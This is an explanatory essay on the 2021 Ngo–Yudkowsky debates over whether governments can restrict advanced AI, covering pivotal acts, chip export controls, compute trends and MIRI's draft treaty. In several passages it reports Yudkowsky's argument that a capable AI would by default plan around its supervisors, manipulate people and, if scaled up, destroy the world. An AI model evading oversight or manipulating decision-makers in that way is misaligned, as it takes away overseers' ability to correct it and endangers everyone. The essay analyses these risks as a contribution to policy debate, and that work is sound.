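# Ngo and Yudkowsky on whether governments can coordinate to reduce AI risk

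## The 2021 conversations and why government action mattered to them

In September and October 2021, Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers who study the risks of advanced AI, debated in a series of online text chats how likely such AI is to cause a catastrophe. Both thought the danger was real. Ngo was less pessimistic, partly because he expected governments to respond to it, while Yudkowsky expected almost no useful response. They wrote mostly about how advanced AI reasons and repeatedly postponed discussing politics. Government action still mattered to their debate because the more governments can do to reduce the risk, the less an AI would need to do to reduce it.

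Yudkowsky worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit he had co-founded in Berkeley, California. In a podcast interview, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Filan (2022) introduces him as an early proponent of the idea that AI might threaten human existence. Ngo was by then working on AI governance and forecasting at OpenAI, and had earlier been a research engineer at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, moderated the chats and wrote summaries between them. Several others left comments. The most useful ones on governments came from Carl Shulman, who knew more than either debater about the history of arms treaties and the economics of chip factories. MIRI lists him under the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford University.

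The exchange appears in four texts, dated here from MIRI's index of the series. *Ngo and Yudkowsky on alignment difficulty* covers their talks on 5 and 8 September, with written follow-ups until the 12th. In *Ngo and Yudkowsky on AI capability gains*, they resumed on 14 September and finally spent part of a session discussing governments. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* is a document from 25 September in which Ngo set out his own position, with annotations by Yudkowsky, Shulman and others. *Ngo and Yudkowsky on scientific reasoning and pivotal acts* covers the last talk, held on 4 October.

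MIRI published the logs almost unedited. Yudkowsky added a note asking readers not to report any point as his main idea, because he had focused on whatever the other person doubted. He was even more guarded about politics. When Ngo asked him on 14 September to describe how governments would respond to AI, he objected that he had only weak defaults to offer, not a specific forecast.

### The terms

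Both men used "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean, roughly, AI that can do most of the intellectual work humans can do. Ngo admitted to Filan that the definition is imprecise, because nobody yet understands what general intelligence consists of. Alignment is the task of making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers intend. Ngo roughly equates it with obedience, meaning that the system follows the intention behind an instruction and then waits for the next one. He calls a system misaligned if it seeks power for itself.

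Yudkowsky uses "pivotal act" to mean an action strong enough to stop anyone else from building an AGI that destroys the world. A successful pivotal act ends what Soares calls the "acute risk period", the time when someone could build such an AGI and nothing reliably prevents it.

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from modestly useful to far beyond human ability. It matters to politics because a slow takeoff would give officials years to react to increasingly strange AI. On 5 September Yudkowsky guessed that the world would spend less than five years with AGI of roughly human ability before someone could scale it up to a lethal level. Ngo expected a slower and richer run-up, but in the 2022 interview he would not say whether it would last more than a couple of years. He thought people would react too slowly unless they prepared in advance.

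### Yudkowsky's opening argument

Yudkowsky put his case within the first ten minutes of the 5 September chat. It runs in five steps.

1. AGI becomes possible, and then it becomes possible to scale AGI up to dangerously superhuman levels. In the best case only a very few actors have it at first, and they manage to hold back from scaling it to the point where it destroys the world.
2. This situation lasts between 3 months and 2 years. After that, too many actors have AGI code that will destroy the world if any of them turns up its intelligence.
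3. Somebody must therefore use the interval to do something that stops all the rest.
4. Humans without AGI have no such act available. If they had one, they could carry it out today.
5. The first actors must therefore do it with their AGI, and must align that AGI well enough that it performs a very powerful act without killing everyone.

The 3 months and the 2 years are Yudkowsky's judgement, and he gave no derivation for them. He applied them to a best case in which people had already solved "a lot of other social difficulties". He therefore assumed a fair amount of good behaviour by the leading developers, and still concluded that the outcome would be bad unless the last step succeeded.

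Yudkowsky illustrated how drastic the act would have to be with the example of building self-replicating nanomachines that melt every GPU, the kind of chip used to train AI models. He was not proposing this, but using it as a stand-in for another act. He said the other act would be easier to align an AI to perform, but was also outside the range of ideas that politicians can respectably discuss.

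Yudkowsky argued that the last step is hard because an AI that gains one ability also gains closely related ones. An AI that learns to drive red cars very well can also drive blue ones, whether or not anyone wanted that, because the two skills have nearly everything in common. In the same way, he argued, an AI able to invent a new branch of engineering will by default be able to plan around the people supervising it. A weaker AI would be safer, but it must still be capable enough to be useful. He remarked that if a rock could save the world, he could build a very safe rock. He knew of no pivotal act that needed only an AI that proves theorems, but said he would be extremely interested in one.

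When Ngo summarised Yudkowsky as believing that alignment methods "will not be good enough", Yudkowsky had him change it to a statement about the current trajectory. He thought humanity was well over an order of magnitude away from surviving on that trajectory, but that people could still depart from it.

### Where governments could break the chain

Government action could matter to this argument by lengthening the time between the first AGI and the spread of AGI to everyone, or by replacing the pivotal act.

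Time matters a great deal in Yudkowsky's account. He repeatedly said that almost any safety property is possible in principle, and that an engineer with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could build nearly any kind of mind, but he doubted that anyone would find the methods soon enough. When Ngo described him as holding that no training method yields an AI that spends 99% of its thought on the task and 1% on manipulating people, Yudkowsky replied that he meant the methods people come up with first, in the 3 months or 2 years they have. A government that could hold everyone else back for a decade would allow more time to find better ones.

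On 14 September, Ngo asked Yudkowsky about two hypotheticals. If only two centralised actors could ever build AGI, Yudkowsky answered, the world would be "VASTLY safer", but would still have less than an even chance of survival. He gave the same answer for a world where the US government was ten years ahead of everyone else, a lead he called "impossibly miraculous". On 4 October, he accepted that the great powers could keep AGI locked up for seven years if governments controlled all the chips used for training, provided that the AGI's owners weren't tempted to turn it up and everyone knew at what setting it would become lethal. He did not think real AGI would be like that. He thought that coordination would help a lot, but that nobody would achieve it and that it would not be enough on its own.

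Near the end of the 8 September chat, Ngo raised the bolder possibility of replacing the pivotal act. He suggested that AI could help monitor every potential AGI project closely enough that the United States and China could run a joint project without each fearing that the other was secretly racing. Or it could supply "arguments/demonstrations/proofs" of the danger that would frighten the key decision-makers into slowing progress. He correctly predicted that Yudkowsky would find neither strong enough. Yudkowsky replied that effective monitoring was not politically feasible, judging by how countries behave in history books, and that a feasible version would fail once the know-how spread. He also asked why the monitoring plan should not be tried now, since the AI contributed little to it, but immediately added that nobody should try because the attempt would backfire. Supplying compelling enough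 arguments, he said, amounted to superhuman manipulation, about the worst domain in which to try to align an AI.

The reply about manipulation addresses only part of what Ngo had proposed. A laboratory demonstration of an AI behaving dangerously doesn't require a superhuman persuader, though it does require an audience willing to look. One possible answer to the question of why not monitor now is that governments may refuse today what they would accept after living with powerful AI for some years. Ngo had said as much on 5 September, when he said he expected early AGI-like systems to create great wealth and scientific advances first, in a world that took the prospect of AGI much more seriously.

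Whether there will be such years depends on takeoff speed, so the political dispute is partly a technical one. On 14 September, Soares suggested that Ngo pictured the decisive politics happening after a century's worth of progress in ten years, with everyone much richer and a couple of warning shots (alarming incidents short of catastrophe) already past. He suggested that Yudkowsky pictured it happening "the day after tomorrow", with chatbots that hold realistic conversations in place of the warning shots. Ngo agreed with this description. In his write-up, Ngo attributed Yudkowsky's low expectations of governments to his belief in a faster takeoff and his lower opinion of their competence.

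Yudkowsky said on 14 September that politics did not seem to him the most productive subject, but that it might underlie their technical disagreements, because he and Ngo disagreed about what an AGI would have to do for the world not to end. Someone who thinks inspections and export controls can greatly reduce the danger needs only modest help from AI and may never have to align the kind of system Yudkowsky feared, while someone who expects nothing from politics needs the nanomachines or something like them.

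The logs contain little about governments, partly for incidental reasons. Ngo said on 8 September that his comparative advantage, and probably Yudkowsky's, lay in questions about cognition. He added that he felt less of an expert on geopolitics and that claims about it were more sensitive to make in public. Soares offered to remove sensitive passages from the record, but Yudkowsky was reluctant because the rest of the debate would make less sense without them. Ngo may therefore have had more to say about governments than the published logs include.

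### Does the idea of a pivotal act assume the conclusion?

Ngo also objected to the pivotal-act framing itself. On 5 September he had been saying, in effect, that one could not rule out various good outcomes. Yudkowsky asked him to point instead to something he knew that made alignment look doable. Ngo called this fair, but he thought the difficulty came partly from the structure of the framing, which "builds in doom by default".

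The complaint is that assuming the world will end unless somebody performs a decisive act puts the burden of proof on optimists. They have to name the act, and any vague or piecemeal hope doesn't count. Yet people have often contained dangers through regulation, inspection, stigma and luck, without any single decisive act.

Yudkowsky was willing to discuss the objection but did not concede it. He said that lots of people get their optimism by supposing that someone can save the world by doing less dangerous things with an AGI, and he expected this to be a major point of disagreement. Because time was short, Ngo agreed to work within the framing for the moment, and the two never held a separate session on the objection.

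He returned to it in the interview with Filan, where he said that "pivotal action is a little bit of a misnomer". He expected something closer to the world handling the problem as it realized how large the problem was. He thought the measures needed to slow AI down were not so different from things governments already do, such as monitoring uranium enrichment around the world, and he pointed to the cultural pressure that has held back nuclear power. He also hoped that AI systems would take over much of the alignment research. He acknowledged that he could not name a specific proposal he thought would work.

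The objection succeeds against the reading that a single actor must solve the problem in one dramatic stroke. Yudkowsky's premises don't require that, and talk of "flipping the gameboard" makes gradual solutions easy to overlook. But if AGI code spreads, and any one holder can destroy the world by turning it up, then all the inspections and regulations together have to ensure that nobody does. Dropping the word "pivotal" changes who might meet that requirement and how long they might take, but it doesn't weaken the requirement.

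### Soares's two cruxes

In the last talk, on 4 October, Soares pressed for concrete ways in which things could go right. Ngo was cautious, arguing that clear options appear only once a technology takes a definite form. A good plan for controlling nuclear bombs would have been hard to describe before anyone knew how to build one, but once people understood uranium enrichment, they had something to control. Likewise, international limits on compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models, had looked much less promising before modern machine learning made compute so important. Yudkowsky answered that knowing the details of bioweapons had led to treaties that failed. He added that having more parts to regulate doesn't generally make complicated things easier for governments to control. Shulman said the bioweapons treaty had no provisions for verification, meaning checks that other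 parties comply, because the powers cared little about those weapons. The nuclear and chemical agreements had such provisions, and he said they worked. He suggested that the AI counterpart of the bioweapons treaty would be a pleasant, unenforced statement of safety principles, signed by countries that then built AGI anyway. Yudkowsky found that scenario extremely plausible.

Ngo concluded that his next step was to come up with governance plans he could be excited about, which he expected to take a long time. He said this was by then his full-time job, though he felt well behind people who had thought about governance for longer. Months later he told Filan that explaining his views on governance to Yudkowsky had made him realize how much detail they lacked, and that he needed much more specific plans to ground any optimism.

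The log ends with comments from Soares. On 12 September he had suspected that Ngo and Yudkowsky differed mostly over how far AI with shallow, pattern-based abilities could get, and less over which acts would end the acute risk period. By 4 October he saw two big cruxes. The first was whether "deep generality", the bundling of abilities that Yudkowsky described, is a sound concept, including whether it would quickly take AI from harmless to frightening and whether real systems would acquire it before something else had ended the acute risk period. The second was how easy it would be to end that period, for instance by politics or by "nonscary" AI systems alone. He suspected that progress on the second crux depended on Ngo thinking through his governance strategies.

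## How much effort it would take to restrict advanced AI

Before Soares named his cruxes, Ngo had tried to estimate roughly how hard it would be to reduce the risk by political means. In the 25 September document on which he and Yudkowsky exchanged comments, he asked how seriously decision-makers would have to take AGI risk to adopt a given measure, and how powerful and competent they would have to be for it to make a significant difference. He combined the two into the "amount of competent power applied" and ranked eight past efforts by it, looking mainly at what the United States had contributed. He then placed three possible AI measures on the same scale.

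| Past effort, from least to most | Details Ngo gave | AI measure he placed there |
|---|---|---|
| Banning chemical and biological weapons | – | The US and China prevent any other country from becoming a leader in AI |
| COVID | mRNA vaccines, lockdowns, mask mandates | – |
| Nuclear non-proliferation | – | – |
| International Space Station | Cost the US about $75 billion | – |
| Climate change | More than $154 billion of US spending, "but not very effectively" | The US and China enforce a ban on AI above a certain level of autonomy |
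| Project Apollo | $156 billion in 2019 dollars; 400,000 people at its peak; over 20,000 firms and universities | The US and China launch a joint AGI project in good faith |
| First World War | – | – |
| Second World War | – | – |

Ngo called the placements "wild speculations" and said he had only just come up with the framework. In rating the ban on autonomous AI, he assumed that the usual pressures that make a technology illegal were already working against autonomous AGI. For the joint project, he cited an article saying that Kennedy and Johnson had offered the Soviet Union a shared Moon mission, and that Khrushchev had come close to accepting. Ngo wasn't sure how reliable the article was, but it surprised him because he had thought of the space race as a contest for prestige that only one side could win.

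The dollar figures are of limited help in judging how hard it would be to restrict AI. Apollo's money went to firms and universities that were glad to have it, whereas a restriction on AI takes income away from people who will fight to keep it. Yudkowsky's reply was mostly about the size of this opposition, while Ngo's scale mostly measures the size of an effort.

### Why AI is harder to ban than chemical weapons

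Yudkowsky called Ngo's first placement "wholly false" and rated the effort needed "closer to WW1". He argued that governments would have to shut down existing chip factories, ban existing clusters of AI chips and stop anyone from building new ones. Many of the countries affected would be profiting from AI, and many would be military allies of the United States, so he didn't expect them to comply without credible threats of force. They would be especially reluctant to sign a treaty that let the United States and China keep advancing AI. He considered chemical weapons different because nobody was making large profits from the infrastructure. People also found the weapons awful, and the public and its leaders understood that everyone would be better off if someone enforced a ban.

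Yudkowsky also found it odd that Ngo had rated the joint project the hardest of the three measures, even though the two governments could agree on it without forcing anything on anyone else. He thought the difficulty of coordination grows with the number of countries, with how complete their participation has to be, and with how much their elites and populations dislike the plan relative to how much they agree it is necessary. By that rule, the joint project should be the easiest.

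Part of this disagreement arises because Ngo had written about keeping other countries from becoming leaders in AI, and Yudkowsky answered as though Ngo had proposed a ban. Returning to the point on 4 October, Ngo gave an example of the pressure he meant. If Britain had seriously tried to block Google's purchase of DeepMind, and the United States had seriously tried to dissuade it, he expected Britain would have given in. Such pressure might well keep an ally from taking the lead in AI. But it wouldn't stop a laboratory a few years behind the leaders from eventually building an AGI that destroys the world, and Yudkowsky's argument requires stopping such laboratories too.

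Shulman agreed with Yudkowsky that an AI ban would be "much, much harder" than the ban on chemical weapons. Chemical weapons had little military value, which he considered central to the deal, and countries have used them since anyway. He said the ban on biological weapons "failed completely". After agreeing to it, the Soviet Union built the largest bioweapons programme in history, and the United States couldn't tell for sure that the programme existed. The treaty had no verification, and it allowed "defensive" research that Shulman considered basically as bad as offensive research. He thought Reagan and Gorbachev might have agreed on verified dismantling of bioweapons programmes if nuclear weapons and the Soviet collapse hadn't been more urgent.

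The lowest step on Ngo's scale therefore includes both a treaty that worked fairly well and one that didn't. Ngo said on 4 October that he would need to check whether important decision-makers had cared about bioweapons or signed the treaty for public relations.

### One supply chain for advanced chips

Shulman's other correction supported Ngo's position. Yudkowsky had compared an AI ban to banning advanced metal-forging techniques so that nobody could get ahead of the United States and China in building aircraft. Shulman replied that metal forging is cheap and done all over the world, while the most advanced chips come from a single global supply chain. He said this makes restriction "vastly easier" if AGI needs large amounts of compute, but that the problem gets much worse if it needs very little.

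The narrowest point in the supply chain is ASML, a Dutch company that makes lithography machines, which use light to print circuits onto silicon. Its most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, a technology no other company has mastered. On 4 October, Yudkowsky wrote that he had "updated somewhat" and that locking down AI chips might take only WW1 levels of cooperation instead of WW2 levels. This seems inconsistent with his first rating, which was already WW1. In September he had associated threats against former allies with a WW1 effort, but in October he associated them with a WW2 effort. He seems to think the supply chain lowers the difficulty by one step, but it is less clear where on the scale he would put it.

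He also worried that the lock might not last, because other countries could copy the supply chain with somewhat older technology. To test this, he asked how long the world would need to rebuild ASML if aliens seized it. Shulman pointed out that one EUV machine has more than 100,000 parts, many of them unique, and that China had spent tens of billions of dollars without catching up. He guessed that the world would fail to rebuild the capacity in 2 years but succeed in 10. Yudkowsky thought this sounded reasonable.

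China has since made enough progress to test the guess. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that former ASML engineers had built an EUV prototype in Shenzhen by early 2025, partly with components from older ASML machines. The prototype produced EUV light but no working chips. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. China began its drive to recruit foreign-based chip experts in 2019, so getting working chips in 2030 would take about eleven years from then. ASML took nearly two decades to get from its first prototype, in 2001, to commercial chips.

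Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, reports that a Shanghai start-up presented a 15-watt EUV light source made mostly from Chinese components in October 2026. The company promised a commercial version in three to five years. But outside experts interviewed by Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, doubted that China could develop a viable EUV machine within the next decade.

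China has moved faster with the previous generation of machines, which use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) reported in July that mass production had begun, with deliveries to major Chinese chipmakers planned for the same year. Only a month earlier, the forecasting group AI Futures Project had predicted that commercial-scale production would come in the mid-2030s, as ChinaTechNews.com (2026) pointed out in *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'*. Output is still small, at five machines a year compared with ASML's 130, according to James (2026) in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*.

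Shulman's guess has held up reasonably well for EUV. But Yudkowsky was also right to worry about older technology, since chipmakers can make fairly advanced chips with DUV machines by exposing the silicon several times.

### What export controls have achieved

US export controls are an example of how governments can use this supply chain to restrict chip production. The United States began pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to keep EUV machines out of China, and extended its controls in 2022. ASML told Reuters that it has never sold an EUV system to a Chinese customer. Three people familiar with the Shenzhen project said that the restrictions had slowed China for years and limited the number of advanced chips that the Chinese electronics company Huawei could produce.

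The United States obtained this from an ally without threatening war, which counts against Yudkowsky's rating. But it asked for much less than he had in mind. ASML still earned about 16% of its net sales in China in the first half of 2026, according to The Straits Times.

The controls have held back Chinese AI models less than Chinese chipmaking. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated in MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, that if the United States alone stopped developing AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A lead that small would leave little time to solve alignment.

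One reason is that Chinese companies can get chips they cannot buy directly. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce a Biden-era rule on worldwide access to AI chips. According to Quartz (2026), this raised the question of whether Chinese firms had then obtained Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips without licences, through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. A year later, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) responded with guidance that exporters need licences to supply any company with a Chinese parent, wherever that company operates. The United States had meanwhile relaxed another rule. Since January 2026, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, BIS has considered sales of some advanced chips to China, including Nvidia's H200, case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them.

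Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries and use them over the internet. BIS (2026) issued a rule in November to bring this remote access under the same controls as physical shipments. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, reports that overseas data centres serving Chinese companies must now identify their end users. Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil require additional licences because the chips might be diverted to China. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents computing power to Chinese customers, is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

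These efforts fit Yudkowsky's rule that difficulty grows with the number of countries involved, because each new route has drawn in more countries. But the United States imposed the controls on China, a rival, which gave China a strong reason to evade them and build its own machines. In all of Ngo's measures, China was one of the enforcers. If China helped enforce a restriction, the largest source of demand for smuggled chips would shrink, and other countries would find the chips much harder to get.

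### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Ngo's best historical argument was that people would have underestimated how well governments could control nuclear weapons. On 4 October he imagined a Yudkowsky of the 1930s hearing an account of the next 80 years of nuclear weapons and calling it "insanely optimistic". That Yudkowsky would have predicted that 30 years after the first bomb, anyone could build one in their back yard, and that governments weren't competent enough to prevent it. Ngo admitted that he couldn't have produced a compelling counterargument at the time. He thought AI would be harder to control than nuclear weapons because it is so much more useful, but he also thought its greater complexity would offer more means of control.

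Yudkowsky answered "Mmmmmmaybe", and agreed that nuclear weapons had gone surprisingly well. He attributed this to specific features of the weapons and the countries involved. Not every country can mine uranium, centrifuges stayed hard to build outside the most developed countries, and the few great powers had no interest in letting the technology spread. Nobody has an incentive to start a nuclear war. Bombs also did not "produce streams of gold and then ignite the atmosphere" once somebody turned the stream up past an unpredictable point.

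Ngo objected that nuclear power is in many ways a stream of gold. After Ngo had left, Yudkowsky replied that nuclear plants resemble narrow AI. He said a country can get richer by building more plants, and some designs help spread weapons, but no plant has an "Unlabeled Doom Dial" that can be turned up for more and more wealth until it destroys everything.

I don't think an estimate of the effort needed to restrict advanced AI should rest entirely on history, and Yudkowsky's didn't. He named three changes that would bring AGI "somewhere in the realm of nukes": more powerful AGI would produce no additional wealth, its makers could not keep making the software more efficient, and the setting that destroyed the world would be clearly labeled. The comparison with nuclear weapons still gives Ngo a good reason to distrust confident predictions that governments will fail. But it doesn't show that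 AI meets any of the three conditions, and researchers can measure how far AI is from meeting the one about software.

### How quickly the compute requirement falls

Controlling chips works only while a dangerous system needs many of them. Better algorithms and data reduce that number every year. Ngo cited OpenAI's finding that efficiency improved 44-fold over seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. Yudkowsky was using this figure when he accepted that the great powers might keep a well-behaved AGI locked up for seven years.

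More recent estimates are much higher. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho (2026) gives a best guess of about 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2-fold and 50-fold. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites an estimate of about 6-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests the rate might be 60-fold, based on tracking the cheapest model to reach each level of ability.

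Suppose a training run needs 10,000 chips today, and the type of chip and the length of the run stay the same. At the rate Ngo cited, the run would need about 227 chips after seven years (10,000 ÷ 44). At Ho's best guess, it would need a single chip after four years. The last column below shows when the run would fit on 16 chips, the largest cluster that MIRI's draft treaty would allow outside monitored facilities.

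| Fall in compute needed | Chips needed after 7 years | Time until 16 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 44-fold over seven years (Ngo's figure) | 227 | 11.9 years |
| 2-fold a year (low end of Ho's range) | 78 | 9.3 years |
| 10-fold a year (Ho's best guess) | Less than 1 | 2.8 years |
| 50-fold a year (high end of Ho's range) | Less than 1 | 1.6 years |

At 10-fold a year, the 44-fold gain that Yudkowsky had spread over seven years would take about 20 months.

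The calculation probably overstates how much a small hidden cluster would gain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that much of the measured progress depends on scale. In its experiments, as Ho recounts, switching from an older type of neural network to the transformer design behind today's language models cut the compute needed 6.3-fold at one small scale and 26-fold at a scale thirty times larger. The results, extrapolated to much larger runs, imply a gain of 2.23-fold a year. At that rate, the example would need about 36 chips after seven years. If governments capped the size of training runs, they might also slow the efficiency gains. Ho warns that the extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude, and suspects that better data accounts for much of the progress.

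Yudkowsky worried less about steady gains than about a new approach to AI as important as deep learning, after which governments would have to control individual chips. Ngo didn't expect another such shift, partly because he thought neural networks had improved fairly continuously over decades.

### MIRI's draft agreement

Under the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent, potentially for decades, the creation of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. The treaty would prohibit training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations (FLOP), and the coalition would have to approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds a lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, the further training a model gets after the main run.

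These limits are strict. By 2025, developers had already trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP, starting with GPT-4. The draft would let people keep using existing models but would stop developers from training new ones on that scale.

To enforce the limits, countries would move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (a common Nvidia AI chip) into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory might own that many. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, so at half that speed 16 of them would need about four years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Someone who wanted to break the limit quickly would need a larger cluster, which is easier to find.

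Much of the verification is modeled on arms control. Inspectors from both countries would approve the larger permitted training runs on site, and members could demand inspections at short notice, as under the chemical weapons treaty. The coalition would track new chips from the factory and look for existing ones using power consumption, supply records, intelligence work and whistleblowers. Shulman complained that the bioweapons treaty had no verification, but that objection would not apply here.

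At the rates in the table, chip limits alone would not work for long, so the draft also restricts research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. Such research is harder to inspect than a building full of chips. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) suggests tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly, and notes that relatively few people can advance the frontier, so a government would struggle to recruit them in secret. A government would not need to recruit them if AI systems could do the research.

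Enforcement also has to reach countries that don't join. MIRI argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, factories and cloud access could work without worldwide membership. The draft provides for sanctions against anyone trying to build superintelligence and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or targeted military action. By Yudkowsky's account, being ready to use force against unwilling countries ranks with the world wars on Ngo's scale. The draft needs less force if the United States and China both want it, since together they could deny most other countries the chips. The main difficulty is getting both to want it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not exist and that the United States would be giving up its lead.

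They believed that the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately. The longer governments wait, the more they would have to do. Barnett considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, and chips difficult to recover once they have spread to unknown owners. A dangerous model would be even harder to contain, because training one may take 10,000 chips or more but running it takes only a few, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy has been deleted.

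## How much effort governments and AI companies would make

MIRI's treaty depends on political will that doesn't exist yet, and in 2021 Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about how much would ever appear. In the document they exchanged comments on that 25 September, Ngo thought it likely that governments and wider society would put as much competent effort into reducing AI risk as they had put into fighting COVID. He thought it plausible, but not likely, that they would match the effort against climate change. On his scale, the COVID level of effort would be enough to keep other countries from leading in AI but not enough to ban highly autonomous AI.

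Ngo expected arguments for alignment to become much stronger as researchers found more compelling examples of misaligned AI, though he had no firm view on how compelling the worst examples before a catastrophe would be. He also thought that any problem becomes easier to understand, publicise and solve as it gets closer and more concrete. He considered this a key reason so many predictions of doom had failed, even ones that seemed compelling at the time. Even so, he concluded that his measures required too much effort to justify his initial optimism about governance.

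Yudkowsky had given his forecast on 14 September, when he and Ngo discussed governments. His simplest guess about how governments react was "They don't." He expected them to prepare for AGI, before it killed anybody, about as well as they had prepared for the mortgage crisis of 2007 before any mortgages defaulted. He put the chance of this at over 50% for any single government, such as the American or British one. He counted their preparation for pandemics before 2020 as the same kind of failure. He added that perhaps two governments somewhere would hold a discussion between two cabinet officials.

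Yudkowsky's upper bound was the cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union to avoid nuclear war. The two governments installed a direct line between their leaders and tried to keep their provocations from leading to a full nuclear exchange. Yudkowsky didn't call this very deep cooperation, but he thought it was more than governments could manage today. He said the United States and Russia could not have installed the direct line in 2021 if it hadn't already existed.

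Ngo and Yudkowsky both used the pandemic to judge governments, but Yudkowsky was describing how little governments had prepared before 2020, while Ngo was describing how much they did once people were dying. Their forecasts are therefore closer than they look, and both could be right about AI if a serious but survivable disaster came first.

### The argument over COVID

Yudkowsky's main example of government failure was the US Food and Drug Administration's decision, early in the pandemic, to ban hospitals from using their own well-established tests for the virus. The official tests were giving bad results at the time, and the shortage of testing was about to do much more harm than a few faulty hospital tests would have. He said nobody could have predicted this particular mistake. The best he could do was expect "a flabbergasting level of incompetence", with the government doing exactly the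 wrong thing in some unpredictable way.

Ngo replied that another possible lesson was that governments will readily restrict new technologies, even at colossal expense, over a small risk of large harms. Yudkowsky called this absurdly optimistic. He thought Ngo was taking a massive failure and looking for an abstract description that made it sound as though governments would do the right thing next time. Ngo then explained that the hopeful reading was not his main prediction, and that he had offered it because Yudkowsky seemed to be picking out the pessimistic interpretations.

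Yudkowsky's best counterexample was gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. He argued that if governments restricted technologies over small risks of large harms, they would have agreed on an effective worldwide ban on this research, and they had not. Ngo asked what could have led anyone to forecast that many countries would respond to Covid with lockdowns of unprecedented severity. Yudkowsky admitted that he hadn't foreseen them. "I didn't even realize that was an option!" he wrote. He had expected Covid to spread everywhere.

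The lockdowns show that governments will accept enormous disruption at short notice, and that a confident pessimist can fail to predict this. But they came after the virus had started killing people. The lack of a ban on gain-of-function research is the closer parallel to AGI, because a ban would have required governments to act on an argument about a disaster that might never happen. The lockdowns become relevant if a clear warning sign from AI comes early enough for governments to act on it.

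### Takeoff speed and the years before AGI

Ngo asked whether the hot line would still be the upper bound in a world that had seen a century of change in a decade and become ten times richer. Yudkowsky did not expect to see that world. He said he expected AGI to kill everyone before self-driving cars were commercialised, though in November he called this statement incautious and suggested rewording it as a very tentative guess. When Ngo asked what impressive technology might come first, Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be surprised by online anime companions that held humanlike conversations, since companies could release those without regulatory approval.

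Yudkowsky also expected gross domestic product (GDP) to stay on its previous trend until the end. He thought regulation and bureaucracy held back the economy more than limits on technology did. He argued that builders could already make houses much more cheaply, but established firms had lobbied for rules that prevented it, and an AI that could design houses would face the same rules. When he and Ngo talked again on 4 October, he added that entrepreneurs would use narrow AI to make billions easily in lightly regulated businesses and would avoid mining, steel and medicine. Ngo agreed that regulation was a huge problem but did not think it was severe enough to cause a fast takeoff. He expected AI's effects to be fairly gradual because people would do whatever AI couldn't yet do.

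In his account of housing, Yudkowsky describes governments restricting useful technologies for decades at enormous cost, which is close to the lesson he called absurd in his reply on COVID. He can still hold both views, because an AI in a laboratory doesn't need a permit the way new housing does. Governments might be very good at blocking AI's benefits while doing nothing about the danger.

Events since then have not closely matched either man's picture. Waymo, a sister company of Google, was already selling driverless taxi rides around Phoenix in 2021 and now sells them in several other American cities, so the remark about self-driving cars was wrong. Yudkowsky's view of GDP has held up better. Axios reported in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) that the US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, partly because companies were investing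 in AI. But output per hour was only 2.1% higher than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026), and that growth rate is at the low end of its range over the past two years. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates that building data centres has raised US GDP by about 0.3%, and calls the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large".

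AI's advances in mathematics do little to settle the disagreement between Ngo and Yudkowsky. In 2021 Yudkowsky said he was "pretty fine" with an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, before the world ended. Ngo predicted that mathematics would turn out to be like Go, so AI could do it with shallow thinking. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis came in November 2026.

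Politicians have therefore had five years with increasingly impressive AI, which is more time than "the day after tomorrow", but without the great wealth Ngo expected it to bring. They may not have much longer. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it had become better at building the next generation of AI.

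### Statements of principle

Shulman's prediction that countries would sign a pleasant, unenforced statement of safety principles came true about two years after he made it. In November 2023, at a summit in Britain, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. They agreed that advanced AI could cause serious, even catastrophic harm, but did not agree to any limits on it or any form of verification. In Seoul six months later, 16 AI companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below a threshold, but they were to set the thresholds themselves. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign even the general declaration. Throughout this period, the companies kept building more powerful models, as Shulman had also predicted.

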